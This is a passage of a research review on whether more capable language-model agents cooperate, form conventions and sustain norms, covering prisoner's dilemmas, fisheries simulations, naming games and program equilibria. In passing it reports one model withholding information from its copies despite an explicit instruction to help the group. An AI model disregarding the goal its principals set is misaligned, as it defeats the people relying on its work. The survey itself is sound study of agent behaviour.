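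This is still a social dilemma. An agent that takes an extra ton gains it immediately, and next month's stock shrinks by two tons, of which the agent's own share is only 0.4 tons. But overfishing can soon ruin the agent along with everyone else. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models. Only the most powerful ever preserved the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Their success depended heavily on communication between agents.

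In this setting, models trained to reason did better. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, repeated much of the original study and added Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. All three did better than the models they were compared with, and models trained to reason outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. In another replication, *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 could sustain the resource, which small models had failed to do in the original study.

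Some of that advantage probably comes from better arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues found that models did better when their prompts told them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Silverio and colleagues found that such prompts helped mainly because they contained numbers, and that explicit figures worked better than abstract ethical advice. An agent that can't work out how many fish the lake can spare may overfish even if its goal is to preserve them. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, by contrast, a model could cooperate by picking an option, without any calculation.

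Mixing models also had different effects in the two games. GPT-4o contributed less after playing with o1, but *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo and Dragomir, 2025) found that stronger models in GovSim drew weaker ones towards their own, more sustainable behaviour. So a better reasoner can lower or raise the others' cooperation, depending on whether it cooperates itself.

### Models released in 2026

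The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as earlier (3, 1, 5 and 0). The models knew the number of rounds in advance and played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

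Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It fell with each generation of OpenAI's small models, starting at 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini, but rose at Google from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's cheaper models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its most capable ones about 70 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a larger model than GPT-5 Nano, cooperated 48 per cent of the time. The smallest models at both Anthropic and OpenAI defected most, which counts against a rule that more capable models defect more.

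The company behind a model predicted cooperation better than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Switching on thinking made little difference in the one Google model that Affonso lists both with and without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. The models also scored fairly similarly on games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons, so the gap in cooperation between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 isn't mainly due to how well they understand games.

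The last round is more informative because the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds, stayed above 54 per cent until the ninth, and then never cooperated in the tenth. A selfish player in the model of Kreps and colleagues would do much the same, keeping up a reputation for as long as it was useful. Claude Opus 4.6 began at almost 100 per cent and still cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. It may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or it may not have applied backward induction. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

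Reasoning models from 2026 also adjust to their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones, a wider gap than models without reasoning showed. All three also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is the best reply whatever the other player does, while the models without reasoning sometimes did not. In this experiment, reasoning models therefore cooperated more or less than the others depending on whether cooperation was worth it.

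Reasoning may no longer matter much when nobody can retaliate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not they reason.

More memory can also reduce cooperation, as *The Memory Curse* (2026) found by varying how many past rounds models could see, from none to 80. When the models reasoned explicitly, they systematically retaliated against past defections. Without explicit reasoning, cooperation still broke down in some games, but erratically and differently from run to run. But when Gemma-3-12B answered without reasoning, it contributed almost every time in the public goods game, however many past rounds it could see.

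### Giving things up without a payoff table

In most of these experiments, a model plays a small game for points. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) instead tests how five recent models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) treat other models during realistic tasks. In one setting, a model has reserved just enough computing time to meet its deadline when a second model arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives up some of its place in the queue. In another, a model works on its own coding task while a second complains on a shared channel that it is stuck on a difficult proof.

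Averaged over seven such settings, Claude Opus 4.8 acted to help or protect the other model 38 per cent of the time, and the rest did so 27 to 32 per cent of the time. The ranking varied by setting. Grok gave up its place in the queue most often but never comforted the struggling colleague, and GPT shared resources more often than it offered comfort.

All five models sometimes did this unprompted, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable models act only in their own interest. But the study doesn't compare models with and without reasoning, and much of the behaviour it counts, such as saying a kind word to a subordinate, takes little effort. Cassel and colleagues also stress that they measured behaviour, not motives. A model might share computing time because it is generally helpful, or because it assumes everyone shares the same goal.

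Claude's willingness to help depended partly on the other model's label. It gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled "Opus 4.8" 51 per cent of the time, but to another copy of Opus labelled "GPT-5.5" only 15 per cent of the time. Claude seldom mentioned the label, and usually justified sharing as efficient and refusing as a need to focus on its own task. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that, in games between all 276 possible pairings of 23 models, cooperation was higher when the two models represented information in similar ways. A model playing copies of itself, as in the free-helping and sanctioning experiments, may therefore cooperate more than it would with different models.

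### Competing explanations for defection

Writing out its reasoning could make a model less likely to miss the choice that earns it the most, but that doesn't explain all the results. In the one-shot public goods game, the calculation is easy because each 100 points contributed returns 50 to the contributor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do that calculation and still contributed in 93 of 100 trials after thinking. Calculation also can't explain why o3 withheld information it would have lost nothing by sending, despite an explicit instruction to help the group. If o3 hoped to trade the information for something, it miscalculated, since its copies finished far fewer tasks than they could have by sharing.

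The prompts may encourage selfishness. Li and Shirado told the models how many points they would earn and that "everything else", including future interaction, was uncertain. They didn't say what the models should try to achieve. In one trial, GPT-4o's list of steps ended with a reminder to "ensure self-interest". When someone asks a model to play a game for points, maximising its points is a reasonable guess at what the person wants, so the model may be trying to do as it was asked. This would explain why longer deliberation leads to defection in an abstract game and why the same kind of model gives up computing time in a realistic one. This explanation fits the free-helping experiment less well, because the goal there was explicit and four models still largely ignored it when others asked for information.

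Language models have also been trained on a great deal of game theory, and a reasoning model has more room to recall it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told their models that they were in a "public goods game", for which the textbook one-shot answer is to contribute nothing. The defecting models' talk of Nash equilibrium is consistent with their recalling that answer. But textbooks also teach that cooperation can pay off in repeated games, and Li and Shirado did not tell their models the number of rounds, partly because the models might have learned this. The harmony game helps test for recall, because a model that merely recited the usual lesson about the prisoner's dilemma would have defected in it, whereas the 2026 reasoning models chose according to the payoffs.

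Li and Shirado suggest that training is responsible. Developers use human feedback to make chatbots considerate, which would explain the spontaneous giving. Reasoning techniques draw partly on programs that beat people at poker, and developers test reasoning models on exams and contests. A model trained this way might treat every problem as one in which somebody has to lose. But a mathematics exam has no opponent, so training on one doesn't necessarily teach a model to beat anybody. Li and Shirado also didn't test the idea by training a model.

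Differences in training fit the broader evidence best. They can explain why thinking affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B so differently, why OpenAI's models cluster together when helping is free, and why cooperation rose among Google's models but fell among OpenAI's small ones. But "training" covers everything a company does to a model, and nobody outside the company can tell from these results whether the cause was the choice of reasoning problems, the human feedback, or a deliberate decision to make the model harder to exploit. Training may also interact with the prompt. When a prompt doesn't state a goal, the model has to assume one, and different companies may have trained their models to assume different goals.

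### Separating ability from preference

A better experiment would use the same model and change only how much it reasons. The model would be told its goal in some versions of each game but not in others. A model told to maximise its own points no longer has to choose between selfishness and generosity, so any remaining effect of reasoning should come from ability. The table shows the results to expect from several tests if reasoning only improved a model's calculations, and if it only made the model more selfish.

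| Test | Better calculation | More selfish aims |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot dilemma, no stated goal | less cooperation | less cooperation |
| One-shot dilemma, told to maximise own points | less cooperation | no change |
| One-shot dilemma, told to maximise the group's points | as much cooperation or more | less cooperation, if the model ignores the goal |
| Repeated dilemma with a partner who retaliates, told to maximise own points | more cooperation | no change |
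| Second player in a trust game, no stated goal | no change | returns less money |

Li and Shirado's one-shot games all belong in the first row, where the two explanations predict the same result. The third row resembles Yadav and colleagues' free-helping experiment, but they compared different models instead of one model at different levels of reasoning. The last row is useful because, as the first section explained, the second player already has the money and has nobody left to predict.

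The experimenters would also need to ask the model what each choice would earn and what it expects the other player to do. They should ask in separate trials, so that the questions don't prompt the model to calculate when it plays. They should also hide the names of familiar games, shuffle the option labels, and use partners with fixed strategies instead of copies of the same model. The test would have to cover models from several companies, because reasoning mattered much more in one of the two models that Li and Shirado tested with reasoning switched on and off than in the other.

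## Do conventions and norms still form among more capable language models?

In a coordination game, unlike in the last section's dilemmas, a model can't score more by defecting, so better reasoning shouldn't stop models from settling on a convention. Researchers have tested this mainly with the naming game, in which players meet one partner after another and try to choose the same name as each partner. Centola and Baronchelli's participants played it by naming a picture of a face.

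Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired up 24 copies of a language model and had each copy pick a letter from a list of ten. Both copies gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had access only to its own last five interactions, and the prompt described a game with one other player, without mentioning a population. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama models. Every population settled on a single letter. Three of the models did so by about the fifteenth round, and Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Groups of 200 also agreed, in about as many rounds as groups of 24.

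### How a group comes to prefer one letter

Some letters became the convention much more often than others, though any letter would have worked equally well. This happened even with models that showed no preference when tested alone. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is about chance. It nearly always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch.

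The bias appeared in the third interaction. A copy that had failed with M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share rose to 56 per cent. Each extra success with M then put more Ms into other copies' memories. A developer who tested only one copy's first move would miss the bias, because it appears after the copy has built up a history.

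Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the letter the group had not settled on, to see how many it took to overturn the convention. In experiments with people, it takes about a quarter of the group. Among the models it took from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. In Young's theory of conventions, two equally good conventions should be equally hard to displace. Here one was much easier to displace than the other although the payoffs were identical, and Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker convention even when no such agents were added.

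### Larger groups and longer memories

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) looked for the size at which a group of agents stops agreeing. Each agent supports one of two meaningless opinions, *k* or *z*, and gets no reward for agreeing with the others. One agent at a time sees a list of what all the others support and chooses again.

The agents tended to join the majority, and one number, β, describes how strongly. If *m* is the majority's lead as a share of the group, an agent supports the majority with probability

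½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

In a group of 50 that splits 30 to 20, *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent has a 60 per cent chance of joining the majority, which matches the majority's current share, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, the chance is 77 per cent and the majority keeps growing. To become unanimous in a reasonable time, a group needs a β above about half the natural logarithm of its size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for a thousand.

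For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group in the study. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two of the weaker models, did not agree in any of 20 attempts with groups of 50. Across the models, the limit rose steeply with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The fit isn't perfect. GPT-4o came out a month after the version of GPT-4 Turbo in the study but had a much lower limit.

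This is the clearest evidence that stronger models are better at reaching agreement, though it may mostly measure how well they read a long list. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that models recognise a three-to-one majority perfectly in a group of any size, and that only narrow majorities become harder to recognise as the list grows. But in simple counting tasks, De Marzo and colleagues had found little difference between models or between short and long lists, which suggests that the social setting matters too. If reading is the problem, adding a one-line tally of the votes should remove the limit without changing the model.

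More memory, however, can make agreement harder. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each copy could interact with only three neighbours and remember its last two, five or ten interactions. On networks with short paths between any two copies, partners with a memory of two interactions chose the same letter 99.6 per cent of the time by the end, compared with 85.2 per cent for those with a memory of ten. Longer memories also left more competing letters in use on every type of network.

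Remembering how they had solved the problem before could only help Lewis's telephone callers, because both remembered the same precedent. In these networks each copy has a different history, and a copy with a long memory retains mismatches from before its neighbours changed their choices. Copies that connected two clusters had the most conflicting histories and matched least often.

The choices were close to what Young's simplest players would make. A rule that expects partners to keep acting as they recently have, and makes the best reply, predicted the choices better than a rule that repeats whatever has worked. When Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of the same histories to Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer model from another company, it made the same choice in 95 per cent of cases. But they told the models to answer without explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a model that thought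 about its history would discount the older entries.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied populations of up to 100,000 agents in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have at most 1,024 full histories, so the researchers could look up how likely a model was to choose each word after each history instead of querying it every time. They used 11 pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", from a benchmark for stereotypes. The table below shows the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, first when all 10,000 agents could meet one another and then when each had four fixed neighbours.

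| Model | Favoured word, everyone meets | Favoured word, four neighbours | Other word, everyone meets | Other word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| **Phi-4** | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| **QwQ-32B** | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |

QwQ-32B, the only one of the four models that its developer trained to reason at length, stuck most firmly to its favoured words. But this is only one model, and the tables record only how likely each answer was, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning caused the result.

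An agent's position in the network mattered at least as much as the model. On networks where a few agents have many connections, the median critical share was 3 per cent if the committed agents held those positions, 16 per cent if they were scattered at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest connections. The network could also determine whether a convention formed at all. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when any two could meet, but always did when each had four fixed neighbours. Centola and Baronchelli's human players, by contrast, agreed when anyone could meet anyone and split into local groups on a ring.

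### Do the models recite experiments they have read about?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that Flint Ashery and colleagues saw conventions emerge. Language models have been trained on the literature on coordination games, so they may be reproducing its results. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said they should repeat a successful choice, and many also predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation makes players keep the last word that matched, which makes agreement more likely in later rounds whatever the model does.

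The original researchers' *Reply* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) points out that the rule about keeping a matched word applies to each pair separately. Different pairs start with different words, so if everyone stuck to their first success, the population would never agree. The researchers also asked the models how many opponents they had, and the answer was always one. The models that predicted convergence were therefore thinking of a two-player game, which doesn't explain how 24 players came to agree. A model also couldn't learn from the literature which letter to choose. And a model following the textbook advice to stick with an established convention would not have given way to a committed minority.

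The reply is convincing about the choice of letter in the naming game and its later reversal, but it doesn't rule out that recall helps at each step. That kind of recall doesn't undermine the case that capable agents keep their conventions, since a driver who has read Lewis still has every reason to keep right. Recall matters more when someone uses the models to learn about people, or when the remembered answer is wrong for the game being played. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall is a greater concern in other games. In informal tests in early 2024, most models cited published research in their answers as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining experiment.

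### Twelve models and a shuffled list

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, built a set of tests called SILICA to distinguish whether models were recalling known results or responding to the situation. He tested twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, in more than 9,000 runs across five kinds of game. He varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and in some versions changed the payoffs so that the well-known result was no longer the profitable one.

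Ten of the twelve models formed conventions in the naming game, again with 24 agents and ten names. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B never did. Alibaba's later models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, always succeeded, as did the other Qwen3 models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Six models had agreed by 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. Bin Tareaf had kept detailed records of the runs for five of them, and in each of the first twenty interactions both agents chose the first name in the list. Two players choosing at random would match once in ten tries. Because the agents agreed before they had any experience with one another, he first concluded that they were retrieving a convention instead of forming one.

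Then he noticed that every agent saw the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, and they still settled on the same name as before. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as it had with the shared order. Every model that agreed was still at least twice as fast as a standard simulation of simple agents, which typically took 2,076 interactions.

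So the agents coordinated partly because they were copies that favoured the same name, and partly by adjusting to one another once the shared list no longer led them to the same choice. Choosing the first thing that comes to mind works only among players who think alike, as copies do. A mixture of models from different companies might find it much harder to agree.

Whether a convention formed also sometimes depended on wording unrelated to the game. Phi-3 formed one in 90 per cent of runs, but never when Bin Tareaf presented its character description as a table instead of a sentence. Llama 3.1 8B always formed one when he told it to be self-interested. The same instruction eliminated cooperation by Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Game theory predicts this contrast between a coordination game and a social dilemma, although the two results come from different models.

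### Payoffs that contradict the textbook

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third of the points, giving up points to refuse an unfair deal. Bin Tareaf changed one rule so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. A responder who wants as many points as possible should now reject anything below 40 and accept anything above 40. He gave each model a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points.

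Only R1-Distill, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. It rejected offers of 37 or less more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points respectively. People switch at roughly the same point as Qwen3-32B in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even taking 10 points when it could have had 40.

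Qwen3-32B also seemed to recall an experiment where it didn't apply. Bin Tareaf altered a ten-round dilemma so that cooperating always earned more points than defecting. The model cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in the last round in 32 per cent of games. Defecting at the end follows from backward induction in the ordinary game, but in this version it only lost the model points.

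R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason, responded best to the payoffs in front of it. That fits the 2026 reasoning models in the last section, which cooperated when cooperation was the best reply. But R1-Distill completed only part of the tests, and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning mode in the Qwen3 models, so he didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. He also gives two accounts of R1-Distill's naming game, one in which shuffling the names did not slow it down and one in which all the models he tested slowed down or became unreliable.

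Responding well to payoffs helps models in a coordination game, where the payoffs support the convention, but it has both benefits and drawbacks for a norm of fairness. As proposer, R1-Distill offered an average of 20 points, half of what people offer, although two models without reasoning training offered almost as little.

### Norms that take something to enforce

Conventions are self-enforcing, but a norm against taking too much may need someone to punish those who break it. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fishery in which groups can make and enforce such a norm. As in GovSim, overfishing destroys the stock, but unlike GovSim's agents, these aren't told how their actions affect their payoffs, so they can't calculate the sustainable catch from a formula or recall it from a familiar game.

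The fish that remain after a harvest, *R*, grow by

*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*),

where *K* is the most the water can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Suppose *K* is 100 and *r* is 0.4. A stock of 50 grows by 10 and a stock of 20 by only 6.4. If ten agents must each eat 0.8 a round, the larger stock feeds them indefinitely and the smaller one doesn't. An agent that runs out of food drops out of the simulation.

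In each round, agents decide how hard to fish and may give up some of their own wealth to punish another agent. They also see how well a few others have done and can learn from the successful ones. Finally, each agent proposes a rule for the group in plain language, and they all vote on which one to adopt. The vote gives every agent evidence of what the others expect, which is part of what a norm requires under Bicchieri's definition.

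Learning from successful neighbours can spread overfishing as easily as restraint. Gupta and colleagues first tested the design with simple programmed agents, which use the same logit rule as Nax and Newton's players to decide whether to copy another agent. With the noise η at 1, a restrained agent has an 88 per cent chance of copying an overfisher who earns 2 more. A punishment of 3 leaves the overfisher earning 1 less than the restrained agent, and the chance falls to 27 per cent. Cooperation among these agents faded after the researchers switched punishment off in round 15.

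They then ran language models in rich and scarce environments, starting from altruistic or selfish strategies. Punishment and social learning could produce cooperation with several models, but some models consistently sustained it better than others. So norms that require sacrifices can form among language models even when they aren't given a payoff table. Whether these norms survive among better reasoners depends partly on who is willing to punish, since punishing takes wealth from the punisher and benefits everyone. In Li and Shirado's experiments, reasoning models were less willing than others to punish a partner who gave nothing back.

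Punishment can also do harm. In SILICA's public goods game, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 per cent of what players could contribute. In human groups, the option to punish usually raises contributions. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishing. These results may differ from those of Gupta and colleagues partly because their agents could vote on what counted as an offence and SILICA's players could not, though the games differ in many other ways.

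### Conventions between people and models

All these populations consisted of copies of one model. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), Jones, Lombardi and colleagues compared pairs of people, pairs of AI players and mixed pairs. Both partners saw the same grid of ambiguous figures made of simple shapes. One described a figure for the other to pick out, and they swapped roles each turn. Each of ten figures came up five times. Every AI player was GPT-5, a reasoning model, set to low reasoning effort.

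| Pair | Correct, first time through | Correct, fifth time through | Words per description, first to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 81% | 93% | 20 to 6 |
| **Two copies of GPT-5** | 56% | 99% (by the fourth time) | 58 to 56 |
| **One of each** | 54% | about 70% | ends near 30 |

The copies of GPT-5 formed more accurate and more consistent conventions than people did. Their low score at the start suggests that they developed these conventions during the game rather than describing the figures alike from the beginning. But a similar study by Zeng and colleagues, in which the same partner always gave the descriptions, found that pairs of AI players became less accurate over time.

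People called a figure "the ice skater" and soon needed only a few words to describe it, whereas GPT-5 kept listing triangles and angles. Jones and colleagues suggest that people shorten their descriptions because speaking and listening take effort, and that a model doesn't have this reason to be brief. If so, cognitive limits explain why human conventions are short, but not why people form them.

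Mixed pairs did badly partly because people often proposed a nickname that GPT-5 didn't adopt. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was also no more likely to reuse its earlier wording after a success than after a failure. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short descriptions and analogies. Its messages became as brief as people's, it began to reuse descriptions that had worked, and 59% of its partners now thought it was human. Mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people, though two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well.

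As with Lewis's precedents, both partners have to find the same resemblance natural, and a person and a language model may not both see a skater in the same picture. Each partner in a mixed pair could form conventions with its own kind, so neither lacked the ability. More reasoning might help a model guess what a person will see, but only if the model knows enough about how people look at pictures.

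### Solving a game and simulating people

Researchers could use language models to simulate people with better memories or deeper foresight and see how their norms change, but only if the models can first match people of ordinary ability. SILICA suggests that they do so mainly at the start of the public goods game. In the first round, eight of eleven models contributed about half of what they had, as people do. By the tenth round, people contribute only about 15 per cent. No model came close to that, and seven of the eleven contributed more than they had in the first round.

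Larger models didn't consistently behave more like people. Bin Tareaf included a game that measures how many steps ahead people think. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. People most often ask for 17. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made choices steadily closer to people's, and the 32-billion-parameter model's were very close. In the public goods game, however, the same model began by contributing 15 per cent and ended at zero, so its choices in the first game were a very poor guide to its behaviour in the second.

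Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes a solver, which looks for the best move, from a sampler, which behaves as people plausibly would, conceding late and settling for imperfect deals. Five agents negotiated over a regulation for up to 15 turns, knowing that an authority would decide whatever they left unresolved. Andric used models from four families. The agents reached one agreement in the 180 runs without reasoning and none in the 135 runs with it, so reasoning neither caused the failure to agree nor fixed it.

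It did change how the failure looked. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-offer on every turn of every run. DeepSeek V3.2 behaved more like a human negotiator. In a scenario about rationing electricity, its agents softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs and no two runs followed the same path, but all 15 ended without a deal. Someone who judged the simulation only by how varied and lifelike the bargaining was would have missed this failure.

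Agreement was possible, since simple programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached it in 14 of 15 runs. The language models reached it in 141 of 180 runs once each agent kept private notes on each side's concessions and the issues still open. Giving the agents a ready-made summary of the other parties' concessions had no such effect, so they apparently had to keep the record themselves. But with notes, the agents agreed more often than is realistic. American agencies that negotiate regulations with the affected parties reach full consensus about a third of the time, whereas Gemini's agents agreed in 43 of 45 runs and GPT-5.2's in 25.

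## What can sustain cooperation among agents that reason well?

Most of the language models in the last two sections formed conventions easily, but many defected in one-shot dilemmas. Changing the game can make cooperation serve each player's interests. The simplest change is to repeat the game with no known end, which works even for players with unlimited memory and foresight.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, let δ be the chance of another round after each one. Suppose both players cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for good. Whoever defects first gains 2 immediately, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. On average there are δ/(1 − δ) later rounds, so cooperating is a best reply if

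2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is credible, since defecting is the best reply to someone who will always defect.

Permanent punishment hurts the punisher too. Two good reasoners who had stopped cooperating would both gain by starting again, and if they foresaw this, the threat might not deter them. A milder punishment can be enough. If both players defect for two rounds and then return to cooperating, the first defector loses 2δ + 2δ² on average, which outweighs the gain of 2 from defecting when δ is above about 62 per cent. A single round of punishment is never enough with these payoffs.

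According to the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, this game has an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that the players could produce between them and that gives each more than 1, the amount a player can guarantee by always defecting. For example, Row might cooperate in every round while Column cooperates only in odd-numbered rounds, with permanent defection if either departs from the pattern. Row averages 1.5 and Column averages 4. When δ is above about 84 per cent, Row does best to keep to this pattern, because deviating would soon leave Row with 1 a round. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that perfect reasoners can cooperate but doesn't predict that they will.

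### When partners change

Retaliation is harder when players keep meeting new partners, because someone other than the wronged player has to do the punishing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition with three other ways of supporting cooperation, including a reputation system that shows players how their current partner has behaved before.

A reputation system needs a rule for judging that behaviour. Under a rule called standing, everyone begins in good standing and loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing. Players cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. The arithmetic is the same as before, since a player who betrays a partner in good standing gains 2 once and then faces defection from everybody.

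Applying the rule takes a lot of information. If Ann learns that Bob defected against Carol, she can't tell from that alone whether Bob is a cheat or was rightly punishing one. She needs to know whether Carol was in good standing, which depends on how Carol treated Dave and whether Dave deserved it. If Ann sees only Bob's moves, she may punish him for punishing Carol, and people who expect that will be reluctant to punish anyone. Better memory and reasoning help here, unlike in Neyman's model, where cooperation depended on players being unable to count the rounds.

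### Mediators and contracts

Players who meet only once can still cooperate if a third party can act for them. This mediator publishes a plan in advance, and each player can either delegate the choice to the mediator or make it themselves. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes the following game, with the row player's payoff first.

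| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating never gives a player less than defecting, and it gives 2 more if the other player delegates. With this mediator, a selfish player should therefore delegate if they see any chance that the other will, whereas the stag hunter needed to be at least 75 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who is certain that the other will defect gets 1 whether they delegate or defect.

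A contract can remove even that possibility once both players have signed it. Suppose they agree that a lone defector must pay the cooperator 3 of the 5 points gained by defecting. Cooperating then yields 3 whatever the other player does, while defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If both players understand this, they both cooperate and neither has to pay.

Both players have to accept the contract before it takes effect. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that letting each player commit to payments without the other's consent doesn't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand isn't enough either, because each player still does better by defecting, whatever they have promised.

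### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses his CliqueBot as an example. CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. When both players submit CliqueBot, each gets a payoff of 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Cooperation between two CliqueBots is therefore an equilibrium even though they play only once.

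CliqueBot is fragile, since it would defect against a program that differed from it by a single space. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each program seems to be waiting for proof that the other has found a proof. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement. The code of the two programs guarantees that both will cooperate if there is a short enough proof that they will,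 and the adapted argument shows that such a proof exists.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a method that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates unconditionally and every program above it in the chain copies that move. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain has about 20 links on average, and a program that always defects would earn an average of 1.2 against this one, compared with 3 for cooperating. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the simulations multiply faster than they end.

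These programs make cooperation safe by removing doubt about the other player. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, by contrast, players cooperated because they could not be sure what the other was like. A program's code commits it to responding to the other program, whereas Row and Column were free to defect whenever it suited them.

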